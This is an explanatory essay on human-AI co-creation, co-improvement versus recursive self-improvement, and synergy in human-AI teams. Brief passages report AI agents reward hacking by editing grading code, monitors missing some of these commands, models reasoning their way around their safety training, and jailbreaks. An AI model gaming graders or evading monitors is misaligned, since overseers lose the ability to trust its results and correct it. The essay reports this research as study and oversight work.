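# Can humans and AI still create things together when AI advances faster than people can contribute?

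## What counts as a human contribution to work done with a more capable AI?

Human–AI co-creation is work whose result is shaped by both people and AI systems, though not necessarily equally. In *The Boundaries of Automation*, Fourati, Schütze and colleagues (2026) use the related term co-construction for the joint production of outcomes, and they include cases in which a person only occasionally approves or corrects what a largely autonomous system does. For most of the history of computing, nobody had to justify the human contribution because machines could do little without it. In some fields, AI systems now produce research-level arguments within hours, so it is no longer obvious what the person adds.

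A mathematical proof from August 2026 shows why this question is difficult. *Kac's Walk on Rotation Matrices Mixes in Θ(n²) Steps* (Liu, 2026) studies a random process on rotations in n dimensions. Each step picks two coordinate axes at random and rotates by a random angle in the plane they span. At least n(n−1)/2 steps are needed before the accumulated rotation is close to uniformly random. The best earlier upper bound grew faster than this by a logarithmic factor, which Liu's proof removes. The argument, which fills more than 85 pages, came out of about three days of intensive work with Codex, an OpenAI system that ran several AI agents in parallel on the model GPT-5.6 Sol, followed by about a day of repairs. Liu reviewed the theorem statement, the cited sources, the overall structure and the main reductions, but had not finished checking the proof line by line when the paper appeared,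 and so called it a preliminary proof report.

### Ability and speed

A researcher can end up in Liu's position for two separate reasons, a capability gap and a pace gap. The capability gap is how much better the AI is than its human partner at the task. The pace gap is how much faster the AI works or improves than people can follow, learn or respond.

Whether a person can keep up with an AI's work and contribute to it depends on how fast the AI produces that work, as well as on how capable it is. If a system were far better than any living mathematician but delivered only one argument a month, a specialist would have weeks to work through each argument, ask for missing steps and suggest where to look next. But a system exactly as good as its user could write 100 pages a day, and a user who can carefully read only ten would fall another 90 pages behind every day.

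A capability gap tends to widen the pace gap, because harder material takes longer to read. In *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro* (2026), the mathematician and Fields medalist Timothy Gowers described giving that model an open question about sets of integers and their sums. The model took under 17 minutes to improve a known bound and another 48 to write up the result as a preprint. Gowers found that the preprint would have been hard to read, because he would first have had to work carefully through a paper by Isaac Rajagopal, the MIT student whose argument the model had tightened. The preprint went to Rajagopal instead. Gowers also expected any comment on what such models can do to go out of date within months, which leaves little time to learn where a given model is weak.

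### Taking the person away

One way to find out what a person contributed is to ask whether the result would have been worse, later, different or absent without them, given the same AI system, tools and published literature. If the result would have been the same and come just as soon, the person contributed nothing to it, however many hours they worked.

How much a person's absence would have mattered depends on who or what would have replaced them. If nobody had put the question to ChatGPT, there would have been no new bound that week. If another user had asked the same question, the bound would probably have been much the same, and Gowers puts his own mathematical input at zero. Rajagopal would have been harder to replace, because the model built on a framework he had published. The answer also changes as models improve, since a person who is necessary for a result this year may only bring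 it forward by an afternoon with next year's model.

The counterfactual test measures the difference a person made, not the credit they deserve. Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026) showed in *It Pays to Brag?* that when a creator could reach a result by several routes, any rule that distributes the result's whole value and gives no extra credit for overlapping contributions must ignore the routes not taken. For example, a researcher might supply a lemma (an intermediate step in a proof) when the AI would have found another way around the obstacle an hour later. By the counterfactual test, the researcher saved an hour, but a fair credit rule of this kind would still give them the lemma's full share.

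If their theorem also requires that people who contribute nothing get nothing, the rule can reward a creator for choosing a bad route. In their example, one route depends on the creator alone and yields very little value, while the others rest on somebody else's earlier work and yield far more. The creator gets all of the value from the first route and none from the others. Their model is about intellectual work in general, but a person anxious to keep a visible part in an AI-driven project would face the same temptation to choose a worse route.

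### Five roles

It also helps to ask which part of the work the person did. In *From Formulation to Articulation*, Tian and Narayanan (2026) divide research in information theory into four stages: formulating the problem, solving it, verifying the solution and articulating it for human readers. They grade AI's part in each stage. Here it is better to split solving in two, since one party can choose the approach while another carries it out. People and AI divided the resulting five roles differently in the two mathematical cases.

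| Role | Liu's proof | The result Gowers obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | Liu | Mel Nathanson posed it in a paper; Gowers picked it |
| Choosing the approach | Liu set the direction and decided which routes to keep; Codex explored them | ChatGPT, starting from Rajagopal's framework and a question of his |
| Supplying the argument | Codex | ChatGPT |
| Checking | Liu in part; AI agents | Rajagopal |
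| Explaining | Codex revised the text; Liu reviewed it | ChatGPT wrote the preprint; Rajagopal explained the idea behind it |

No person supplied the main argument in either case. The counterfactual test still shows human contributions in other rows. Without Liu, Codex would have had no reason to work on this problem. If someone else had directed the search, the proof might have taken another form. Without human checking, the text could be identical, but readers would have less reason to believe it. Liu treated agreement among AI agents as a reason to check further, never as proof. Without Rajagopal's explanation, the theorem would still be true, but fewer people could use it.

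The contribution of zero that Gowers reports is only his own. Rajagopal's original construction used numbers that grow exponentially with the size of the set. Through Gowers, he asked the model whether sets with similar properties could exist using much smaller numbers, which he did not know. The model found such sets in under an hour, using an idea that Rajagopal says he would have been proud to reach after a week or two of thought. So Rajagopal's question narrowed the search, though the decisive idea came from the model.

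A person can therefore leave some roles and keep others, and strength in one role doesn't predict strength in another. Tian and Narayanan grade the roles separately because a heavily automated search can come with thorough verification, and an exposition written by humans can rest on steps that nobody checked. In autumn 2026, they saw AI changing the solution stage most directly and thought it unclear whether its influence would extend substantially to formulating problems. They also advise against stating a percentage split between human and machine. Hours, pages, proof steps and originality would each give a different figure, and the contributions depend on one another, as when a human reduction makes the machine's lemma possible.

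### Gaining from AI without adding to it

Where a task has a score, two comparisons make the counterfactual test exact. Augmentation means that a human does better with AI than without it, whether or not the AI alone would do better still. Synergy means that a human–AI team does better than the better of its two members would do alone. Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, write P(H) for the human's score, P(A) for the AI's and P(H+A) for the team's:

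- augmentation = P(H+A) − P(H)
- synergy = P(H+A) − max{P(H), P(A)}

Augmentation compares a human-AI team's performance with that of the person alone. When the AI is the stronger member, synergy compares the team with the AI alone, so augmentation can be positive while synergy is negative.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) cites an experiment in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. People alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI's advice 69%. Augmentation was large, because the advice improved people's accuracy by 14 percentage points, but synergy was minus 4 points, because the team did worse than the AI alone. When the same set-up was used to classify pictures of birds, with an equally accurate AI, people alone scored 81% and the team 90%. The team did better than either the people or the AI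 alone, so both contributed something.

On average, the experiments look more like the hotel reviews. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and combine 1,955 measured effects from 420 papers on generative AI. Human-AI teams beat humans alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, teams did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the human or the AI working alone. The same researchers' 2024 analysis, which covered mostly older kinds of AI and an almost entirely different set of studies, found that teams beat humans alone by 0.64 standard deviations and did 0.23 worse than the better of the two.

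Results vary widely between the experiments behind these averages, and the synergy figure is based on the minority of studies that measured the AI alone. The experiments also give participants a set task and a scoring rule, so they provide evidence about supplying and checking answers but very little about choosing what to work on, which a person can do without adding anything to the answer.

Ciancarini and Pareschi, writing about chess, expect human value to move in this way. Once a machine is far ahead on a particular decision, a person who intervenes has few chances to improve the choice and many to spoil it. They call the human at that point an "asymmetric error channel". The same person may still be useful in setting objectives, selecting tools or handling exceptions. The chess record alone cannot show whether those higher-level roles are safer from the same process.

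### Four meanings of "meaningful"

People who ask whether human participation will stay meaningful may be asking whether humans will still improve the output, steer it, understand it, or gain something by taking part.

Contributing to a piece of work and understanding or learning from it can easily happen separately. The people who judged hotel reviews made the output worse than the AI's own, though some may have learned something about fake reviews. Liu steered a proof without yet having followed every line. Rajagopal understood the model's construction well enough to explain it for computer science majors, though he hadn't come up with it. A student who works through a problem that others solved long ago adds nothing to the literature but may become a better mathematician.

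Evidence on one of the four therefore settles little about the others. Fourati and colleagues give the example of a physician who will answer for a treatment that an AI system recommends. A negative synergy score is good evidence that a person did not improve the output, but it has no bearing on whether that physician should be able to review the treatment. Steering may earn less recognition than people hope. Gowers imagines a mathematician who solves a major problem through a long exchange with an AI, giving useful guidance while the AI does all the technical work and has the main ideas. He doubts that we would regard this as a major achievement by the mathematician.

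The four meanings also differ in how well they might hold up as AI improves. Fourati and colleagues concede that the case for human participation based on complementary skills weakens as AI systems improve, unless some useful differences between people and AI persist. They think the reasons based on accountability and learning last as long as people continue to value participation. They rely most on a further reason, which is that people need to steer some work because they decide what they want only by reacting to drafts and alternatives, so there is no finished goal for an AI to carry out.

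### Licklider's interim

The idea that the human share might be temporary is as old as the modern idea of the partnership. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) proposed a close coupling of people and computers that would think better than people could alone. He had tracked his working hours in 1957 and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, by searching, calculating and plotting graphs. Computers would take over that routine work, while people would set the goals, formulate the hypotheses, determine the criteria and evaluate the results. In terms of the five roles, he gave the machine the labour around the argument and left people most of the argument itself, which is the part Liu and Gowers handed over.

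Licklider also named a speed mismatch as an obstacle, but he worried about wasted computer time. A large computer of 1960 was too fast and too expensive to sit idle between one person's requests, so he looked to time-sharing, in which many users share one machine. This keeps the machine busy but doesn't help a reader who cannot keep up with the output.

Licklider did not expect symbiosis to last. He called it "probably not the ultimate paradigm for complex technological systems" and was willing to concede that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future. He wrote that people would set the goals "at least in the early years". Before machines took over, he expected "a fairly long interim" in which people and computers would make the main intellectual advances together. Weston and Foerster take up this hope again in their recent proposal of co-improvement, in which humans and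 AI do AI research together so that both become more capable. A study group for the US Air Force had guessed that machines would do little militarily significant thinking on their own before 1980, so Licklider allowed five years to develop the symbiosis and 15 to use it, adding that the 15 might be 10 or 500.

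## What is claimed for developing AI jointly with humans, and what is the objection from speed?

Licklider expected people and computers to share intellectual work for an interim period of uncertain length. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (December 2025), Weston and Foerster of FAIR, Meta's AI research laboratory, propose organising AI research itself this way. They contrast self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves or their successors with little or no human involvement, with co-improvement, in which people build the first system and then continue doing research with it. They hope co-improvement will lead to what they call co-superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability and also raises the knowledge and abilities of the people who work with it.

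Self-improvement comes in degrees. In ordinary training, a model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) are adjusted automatically, while people choose the data, objective and architecture and write the code. Researchers have handed more of this work to models, which now write some of their own training data, set themselves tasks and score their own answers. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which a system designs a more capable successor, which designs another, and so on. Weston and Foerster considered this still theoretical when they wrote.

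### The work to be shared

Weston and Foerster want people and AI to share every role in a research project, whereas Liu and Gowers left the main argument to a machine. Together, people and AI would look for problems worth solving, build benchmarks (standard tests) to measure progress on them, devise methods, design and run experiments, and analyse the errors, which leads back to new problems. They would also work out safety methods and the values a model should follow, design computing infrastructure, write up results and put them to use.

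Researchers were already using AI heavily in 2025, but Weston and Foerster argue that general progress gives models some skill at collaborating on research only as a by-product. Models became good at coding because developers worked hard on that specifically. Weston and Foerster want developers to do the same for research collaboration, with benchmarks that measure it and training data that improves it. The aim would be better research, rather than more papers from fully automated systems.

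### Three promises and their premises

Weston and Foerster promise faster progress towards paradigm shifts, the changes of method that redirect the whole field. Their past examples mostly pair new data with a new method, as when researchers trained the neural network AlexNet on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. Finding such combinations took people much effort and many dead ends, so help from AI should speed up the search. This is a good argument for augmentation. But to outpace self-improving AI, joint research needs synergy, meaning that people and AI together find paradigm shifts sooner than AI alone would. The past examples can't show whether they would, because no AI could do research alone when people built AlexNet.

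They also promise more transparency and steerability. This requires people to understand the research well enough to notice a wrong turn and to have the power to change course, not just to sign off each step. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, compares the situation to that of a judge deciding on bail after an opaque AI tool has labelled the defendant "high-risk". If experienced judges tend to defer to a fairly simple tool in a familiar setting, researchers will find it harder still to overrule a superhuman AI that vouches for an even more capable successor.

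The remaining claimed benefit is a stronger focus on human-centred safety. An autonomous system told to "solve AI" might do so in a way that ignores human needs, whereas people working with it could object. Weston and Foerster also hope that AI with superhuman skill in machine-learning theory could help people build provably safe systems. This assumes that people will use their influence for safety, and that joint work speeds up safety research at least as much as other research. Weston and Foerster are optimistic that greater capability will itself help. In their view, jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training, work because the model doesn't "understand" what is happening to it. Less encouragingly, Conitzer notes that models trained to reason have begun to reason their way around their own safety training.

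### What followed in 2026

Weston's group has since tried to supply some of the missing benchmarks and training data. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (October 2026) tested how much human direction helps an AI agent build a benchmark. Their agent, running Meta's model Muse Spark 1.1, had to create ten research tasks, test Muse Spark and a weaker model on them, and revise the tasks over ten rounds. If the models score close to 100, the benchmark is too easy to be much use. AI judges rejected versions with broken or pointless tasks, so the agent could not succeed by making the tasks impossible.

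Without human direction, the agent chose its own subject and produced a benchmark on which Muse Spark scored 90. A person then asked, in one sentence, for a benchmark on whether authors' replies to peer reviewers resolve the reviewers' criticisms, and the score fell only slightly, to 84.4. When the person wrote a detailed specification and selected the source material, the score fell to 43.5. A model that had played no part in the revisions showed the same pattern, scoring 80, 81 and 39.1 on the three benchmarks. The comparison is limited because the undirected result comes from a single run on a different subject, and the detailed condition mixes human judgement with better material.

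A second experiment avoids both problems. The agent was building tasks about hard-to-notice bugs that make an AI model train badly. After five rounds it had stalled, and Muse Spark still scored above 92. The researchers then split the run into two copies with the same subject and sources, and gave one copy three instructions: set tasks that take several hours, use complete files instead of excerpts, and grade by how the repaired code behaves. On the best benchmark from each copy, Muse Spark scored 64.2 with these instructions and 88.1 without them. There was no human-only condition, so this is not a full test of synergy, but the person clearly added something the agent had not found by itself. Li and colleagues expect these results to change as models improve.

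Their other results concern whether people can steer such research. They collected 169 records of AI research runs that contain reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high score without doing the intended work, for example by editing the grading code. Most of the cheating had been inserted artificially, and a typical record held one offending command among 264. The best AI monitor, Claude Opus 5, found about 73% of the offending commands on average, and about 70% of the commands it flagged were real offences. People who rely on AI to tell them what happened during a long research run would therefore miss a good deal.

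The group also trained models with simulated users who clarify or change their requests partway through. On programming problems spread over several turns, the share that a 27-billion-parameter model solved at the first attempt rose from 37% to 51%. So developers can train models to work better with people, as Weston and Foerster predicted, although simulated programmers are quite different from research colleagues.

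### The objection from speed

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied to the proposal within weeks in his newsletter. Clark, in *Co-improving AI; RL dreams; AI labels might be annoying*, called co-improvement a sensible goal that may be hard to achieve. He wondered whether its proponents were "grasping for a world that is unlikely to exist" and turning their anxiety into a position paper, and his answer was "Perhaps." The reply is short and doesn't spell out why the world should be unlikely, but an argument can be built from his later writing and that of others:

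1. As AI improves, people supply a smaller share of what research needs.
2. Waiting for people to read, decide and approve comes to cost more time than their contributions save.
3. Developers who do not wait pull ahead of those who do.
4. The developers who waited drop the human part too, or lose the lead to those who already have.

The claims about shares, waiting and competition are empirical. Whether developers then stop involving people also depends on what they value, what they expect their rivals to do and what rules they face.

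There is good evidence that the human share of the work is shrinking. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which Clark wrote with Marina Favaro in 2026, describes people moving from writing code to reviewing it, and from running experiments to choosing which ones are worth running. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) argues that most AI research consists of enlarging a system, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that AI is already good at such work. This gives reason to expect the shift to continue. He estimated at least a 60% chance that AI research and development will happen with no human involvement by the end of 2028.

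Clark also thought AI could not yet invent radically new ideas and would improve itself more slowly without them. Weston and Foerster's case for speed could therefore still hold, because it rests on paradigm shifts. If progress depends heavily on rare ideas and people still have the better ones, a small human contribution could matter a lot. In the stalled benchmark run, three instructions were a tiny part of the work but accounted for most of the later progress.

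The same run complicates the claim about waiting. Anthropic reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck at the company, which supports the objection. But an agent that has stopped making progress loses little by waiting for good advice. Waiting is worthwhile if the advice saves more time than it takes. Li and colleagues' results don't show whether it does, because they measured scores per round rather than hours of human effort.

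The claim that developers who do not wait will pull ahead has the least direct evidence, because nobody has compared similar laboratories that did and did not keep people involved. Some developers clearly intend to try. Schlak reports in *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* (2026) that Recursive Superintelligence, a start-up founded to build self-improving AI, raised more than $650 million within a few months. This funding shows that investors think the approach might work, but it does not show that the approach works.

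### When would rivals drop the human part?

A small model by Conitzer helps explain the last step. Two developers each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. Starting brings a developer a benefit of 1 and causes each of them expected damage of r. If the risks add up, a developer gains 1 − r by starting, whatever the other does, so starting is in its interest whenever r is below 1. But if both start, each ends up with 1 − 2r, so when r is above 1/2, both are worse off than if neither had started.

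Starting a second such process might not add to the risk. Perhaps these processes either always end in disaster or never do, and nobody knows which. In that case, a developer whose rival has already started can gain the benefit at no extra risk.

| Expected damage r | If the risks add up | If two processes are no riskier than one |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/2 | Both start, and both gain | Both start, and both gain |
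| Between 1/2 and 1 | Both start, and both lose | Both start, and both gain |
| Above 1 | Neither starts | Both start, or neither does |

Conitzer illustrates the bottom right-hand case with two tenants in a house that may be extremely flammable. Each would give up candles if living alone. But if one lights candles, the other can't change whether the house burns down by abstaining, and so may as well enjoy some too. He thinks people would mostly end up in this situation by habit, after safely lighting small candles for years until only large ones were on sale.

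The model applies to co-improvement if dropping people from the research brings a similar private gain and shared danger. The objection from speed then holds if developers think the danger is small compared with the gain, or if they think it is large but expect their rivals to go ahead regardless. That expectation could change if developers had good reason to trust one another. Anthropic argues that a laboratory pausing alone would mainly change who is in front, but expects it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Anthropic is one of the competitors, so it has an interest in describing the race this way.

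### The case for needing people less

Besides the delay, some researchers object that human involvement limits what AI can discover. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that an AI trained on human judgments cannot discover strategies that its judges undervalue. They want AI to learn instead from measured results, such as the strength of a new material. Their example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system for mathematics, which started from about 100,000 human-written formal proofs and generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker.

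Weston and Foerster see little cooperation in this vision, and they quote Silver and Sutton's admission that people would have fewer opportunities to intervene. The criticism is fair for research, but Silver and Sutton do keep a role for users. A user could ask for help getting fitter, and the system would translate that goal into measurements such as heart rate and sleep, then correct the translation over time based on the user's satisfaction. Silver and Sutton also expect the time that real-world experiments take to slow AI self-improvement naturally. Their argument about a human ceiling applies to judgments people make before anyone has seen the consequences. It doesn't count against people suggesting experiments and judging ideas by the results, which co-improvement would allow.

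Jeff Clune, a co-founder of Recursive Superintelligence, once worked with Foerster on The AI Scientist, an early system for automating research. He gives three reasons in *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*. He expects the benefits, including cures for all diseases, to outweigh the risks. He thinks humanity will inevitably build self-improving AI, so people who care about safety should help build it. And he thinks self-improving methods can make AI safer, because they can automatically search for a model's weaknesses and help fix them.

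Inevitability is the most serious challenge to co-improvement, but it leaves the timing open. In July 2026, Schlak reported Clune's odds as about 10% within two years and 50% within five. Clune is much more cautious about the near future than Clark, who gives at least 60% odds of a similar milestone by the end of 2028. In the same article, Zitong Yang, who had recently completed a Stanford dissertation on self-improving AI, said that people still had to choose which part of the code the AI should improve, and that AI was not yet good enough at judging its own results.

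Jürgen Schmidhuber, who has worked on self-improving AI for more than three decades, accepts that people will lose their central role. He told an audience in 2016 that AI would colonise the galaxy and that humans would not play a big role there, "but that's ok", according to Futurism's *AI Will Colonize the Galaxy by the 2050s*. TelecomTV's *Moonshot* (2017) quoted him as saying that people could still find beauty in being part of a grander process. His acceptance is a judgement about what is worth wanting, so evidence about bottlenecks or competition cannot refute it. Weston and Foerster say they want something else, but do not argue the point at length.

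### A permanent arrangement or a safer transition?

Weston and Foerster's goal is ambiguous. They expect AI to outpace people in more and more respects and, in the long run, to surpass them by a large margin on every measured task. They also expect successful co-improvement to end in a superintelligence that can improve itself, just as self-improvement would, but with people having had more chances to guide the process. Yet they envision a world in which humans are "always a necessary" part of economic, scientific and other decisions.

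If co-improvement is understood as a transition, it can avoid much of the objection from speed. People would need to stay useful only until the systems they were helping to build were safe enough to continue alone, and they would have longer on Clune's odds than on Clark's. But they would have to get a great deal right by then. Conitzer makes a similar point about automating safety research, where building the final automated researcher is the last part of the work that people do. Small faults could also grow afterwards. Clark gives the example of a safety method that is 99.9% accurate in each generation of AI, which would be about 95% accurate after 50 generations and about 61% after 500.

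A permanent arrangement would have to keep people involved after the AI could manage without them. Conitzer doubts this would be easy, even with a helpful AI, because the process might run too fast or the judgements become too complex for people to follow. Human participation would then be "necessary" only in the sense that people had decided to require it, since the research would no longer depend on it.

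## When does a weaker human partner improve on the machine working alone?

Requiring people to stay in AI research would not by itself improve the research. People could still achieve synergy with an AI that is better at most of the work, because in some cases the person is right and the AI is wrong. This relative advantage can improve the results only if somebody identifies those cases, which is difficult.

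### How selective the person has to be

Suppose that an AI answers a set of questions and a person may override any of its answers. Five quantities determine whether the person helps:

- A is the AI's accuracy, the share of questions it gets right alone.
- u is the share that only the human gets right.
- v is the share that only the AI gets right.
- h is the fraction of u in which the human rightly overrides the AI.
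- f is the fraction of v in which the human wrongly overrides the AI.

Right overrides add hu to the AI's accuracy and wrong ones subtract fv, so

team accuracy = A + hu − fv

When the AI is the stronger partner, there is synergy only if hu is larger than fv, or in other words if

h/f > v/u

The ratio h/f measures how well the person tells the AI's mistakes from its correct answers. The person improves on the AI working alone only if h/f exceeds v/u. A person working alone would score A + u − v, so v − u equals the capability gap. If the two partners are equally accurate, v/u is 1, and the person only has to override wrong answers more readily than right ones. The required ratio rises as the AI's lead grows.

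Take 1,000 questions, of which the person alone would get 800 right, and pair that person with two different AI systems:

| Per 1,000 questions | AI right in 950 | AI right in 990 |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 770 | 794 |
| Only the human right (u) | 30 | 6 |
| Only the AI right (v) | 180 | 196 |
| Both wrong | 20 | 4 |
| AI errors corrected if h is two thirds | 20 | 4 |
| f must stay below | 11.1% | about 2% |
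| Net effect of the person if f is 5% | 11 more right | about 6 fewer right |

In both columns, the person knows the answer to 60% of the questions that the AI gets wrong and acts on that knowledge two thirds of the time. But a person who also wrongly overrides 5% of the answers that only the AI gets right will improve the weaker system's results and make the stronger system's results worse.

With the stronger system, exactly one partner is right on 202 questions, and the person is right on only six of them. Those six answers could improve on the AI working alone, but unless the person can pick them out very reliably, the best policy is never to override the AI.

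The formula doesn't account for discussion, which might lead a person and an AI to an answer that neither would have found alone, or make them abandon one that both had right. It also treats the person's judgment as fixed, although seeing the AI's answer may change it.

### Who is better alone

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, gathered 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, teams did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two partners working alone.

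When people working alone were better than the AI, human-AI teams outperformed the people by an average of 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI alone was better, the teams did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI.

The formula alone doesn't explain this reversal, because a stronger person has to defer to the AI in the right cases, just as a weaker one has to override it in the right cases. The reversal probably comes from how people choose between their own judgment and the AI's. In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Malone says that people who are better at a task are probably also better at knowing when to trust the AI. The fake hotel reviews and bird pictures described earlier fit this explanation, since the team beat both partners only on the birds, where people were better than the AI.

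Another possible explanation is that people generally lean towards their own answers. In more than 95% of the systems, people made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so this habit would do little harm when they were the stronger partner but a lot when they were the weaker one.

The type of task mattered too. Teams lost 0.27 standard deviations when people decided between set options and gained 0.19 when people created something, such as a text or an image. The gain comes from only 34 effect sizes and could be due to chance, although the difference between deciding and creating was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work divides more naturally. A person can supply the idea for a picture while the AI fills in routine detail. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each produced a complete answer, and the person then had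 to choose between the two answers.

When partners handle different parts of a job, the person only has to be better than the AI at their own part, and nobody has to spot the AI's mistakes one by one. Only three of the 106 experiments assigned the parts in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 standard deviations could be due to chance. Vaccaro and colleagues used more studies in their October 2026 analysis of generative AI, and found more augmentation and more synergy in teams that divided the labour. But these comparisons were exploratory, and experiments that divide the labour may differ from the rest in other ways.

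In the newer analysis, people and AI working alone performed about equally well on creative tasks, while the AI was clearly better at decisions. Teams may therefore do better at creative work partly because the gap between people and AI is smaller there. If so, the teams' advantage would shrink as AI gets better at creative work.

### Looking for the answers only people have

Most experiments report each partner's accuracy but not how often each was right when the other was wrong. Two 2026 projects, which share several researchers, measured this.

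In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions, many of which asked whether an AI system was being deceptive or planning something unsafe. Three people answered each question, and their most common answer counted as the human answer. That answer was right 62.5% of the time, compared with 65.3% for Anthropic's model Sonnet. The human answer was right and Sonnet's wrong on 12.7% of the questions, and the reverse was true on 15.5%.

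These figures put v/u at about 1.2, which is a low threshold. Someone who always knew which partner to trust would have scored 78.0%. Shi and colleagues tried to get some of that gain with software that chose between the human and AI answers, mostly by comparing how confident each partner was. They tested 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and partners. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination in hindsight, it scored on average 0.3 percentage points below the better partner alone.

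Part of the 12.7% is probably luck. Someone who guesses at yes-or-no questions will be right on half of those the AI gets wrong, but no method can tell the lucky guesses from the unlucky ones. The 78.0% is therefore an upper limit, and a real team could recover only the part of the 12.7% that reflects what people know.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) had tested a wider gap between people and AI a few months earlier, in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered 68.9% of their questions correctly, and people answered 49.9% correctly. Only the people were right on 8.9% of the questions, so only the AI must have been right on about 28%, which put the bar at about 3. The best rule for choosing between their answers scored 69.3%, 0.4 points above the AI alone, a gain far too small for the study to distinguish from chance. The selection rules kept the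 AI's answer on about 93% to 99% of the questions, so people had little chance to raise or lower the score.

In one set of questions about hidden threats, people were better at noticing attempts to manipulate someone, while the AI was better at technical threats. But on the questions about deception, the model's confidence did not indicate whether it was right, so the software could not identify which questions to pass to a person.

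Both projects used members of the public, and specialists might have recognised more of the AI's errors. But Shi and colleagues chose tasks on which a test model scored below 70%, to leave room for improvement. On tasks that current models do very well, there are fewer errors to correct.

### What advice does to the person's judgment

Showing people the AI's reasoning so that they can check it may make them less able to correct its errors. Shi and colleagues gave people Sonnet's three most likely answers, in random order and with a short argument for each. Overall human accuracy hardly changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%, but on the questions that Sonnet got wrong, it fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. Per 1,000 questions, the number of AI errors that people could have corrected fell from 127 to about 71.

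In one set of questions about AI lying, the model's top answer was sometimes wrong while another of its three suggestions was right. In those cases, people who chose one of the suggestions picked the right one only 11% of the time. Shi and colleagues caution that they did not randomise these comparisons, so other differences between the groups could have contributed.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a study in which radiologists' accuracy in reading mammograms fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45% when a supposed AI gave them wrong readings. More experienced radiologists were misled less, but they were still misled. The review also cites an experiment in which recruiters with a better AI read CVs less carefully and did worse than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one.

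The recruiters' behaviour makes the worked example look optimistic, because in that example the person catches two thirds of the correctable errors whichever system they work with. It's hard to stay alert for an error that turns up once in a hundred answers, and if people pay less attention as the AI improves, h falls at the same time as u shrinks.

Other forms of help may work better. Shi and colleagues cite earlier fact-checking research in which people relied on AI more appropriately when they saw search results and evidence without the model's verdict. They also suggest asking people for a judgment before showing them advice. Either approach would keep the person's opinion more independent but take more human time per question.

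### Where teams have come out ahead

Some recent human-AI teams have outperformed both the person and the AI working alone. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people and a language model decided how much stock to order, each using the recommendation of a conventional optimisation algorithm. In the team, the person also saw the language model's proposal and made the final decision. Averaged over three scenarios, the team scored 0.5338, against 0.4842 for the better of the person and the model alone. This gain of about 10% is very unlikely to be due to chance.

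In one study, however, doctors with access to a language model did worse than the model alone. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports on a trial published in 2024 in which 50 doctors diagnosed written cases and half of them could use the model. Those with the model scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could be chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points more than the doctors without it, so the doctors who could use it missed most of its advantage.

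These two studies differ in too many ways to show why one team succeeded and the other failed. But evidence from image labelling suggests that it matters a great deal whether a partner can tell when it is right. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) compares people and AI models by how well their confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. Teams gained 2.1% when the two partners differed least in this ability and 5.8% when they differed most. If one partner's confidence is informative, the team can follow that partner when it is sure and the other partner when it is not.

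### Ideas and advertisements

Experiments on creative work often lack one of the comparisons needed to show synergy. In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2026) randomly assigned 2,234 people to write and illustrate advertisements with either another person or an AI agent. People working with AI produced 50% more advertisements each. Their text was better, but their images were worse and their advertisements resembled one another more. When the researchers ran the advertisements on X, where they appeared about five million times, those from the two kinds of team performed about equally well overall.

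The higher output is a large practical gain, but no AI agent worked alone, so we can't tell whether people improved on what the AI would have made without them. People may have contributed less as the work went on. Those with an AI partner did 62% less direct text editing than those with a human partner, and they delegated 17% more of the work.

*AI-AI co-creation outperforms human pairs in creative tasks* (Luan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of GPT-4 copies with 102 human pairs on ideas for improving a staff cafeteria, dealing with disruptive office parties and saving water. In one version, one copy proposed an idea and the other criticised it until the critic gave it ten out of ten, usually after about four exchanges. In the other, both copies proposed and criticised. Trained human judges rated the ideas without favouring people. Both kinds of AI pair beat the human pairs on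 creativity and novelty in all three tasks, but the results for usefulness were more mixed.

The study had no human–AI condition and no people working alone, so it did not test synergy and cannot show whether a person would have made the AI pairs better or worse. A few participants left without a partner did work with a chatbot, but the researchers deleted their data. The human pairs took part in December 2023, when GPT-4 was a leading model, so the result understates what current AI can do.

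On the water-saving task, a single copy of GPT-4 was no more creative than the human pairs, and only the AI pairs did better. This suggests that a second copy of the model can supply some of the criticism a person might have offered. Studies of whether a human critic is worth having should therefore compare the human–AI team with an AI team as well as with a single AI.

Shi and colleagues provide a little evidence that people offer more variety than another AI when judging answers. If someone always knew which partner to trust, pairing people with Sonnet or Google's Gemini would score 78% to 79%, compared with 75% for pairing the two models with each other. People's errors also overlapped less with either model's errors than the models' errors did with each other, though some of that difference could again come from human guessing.

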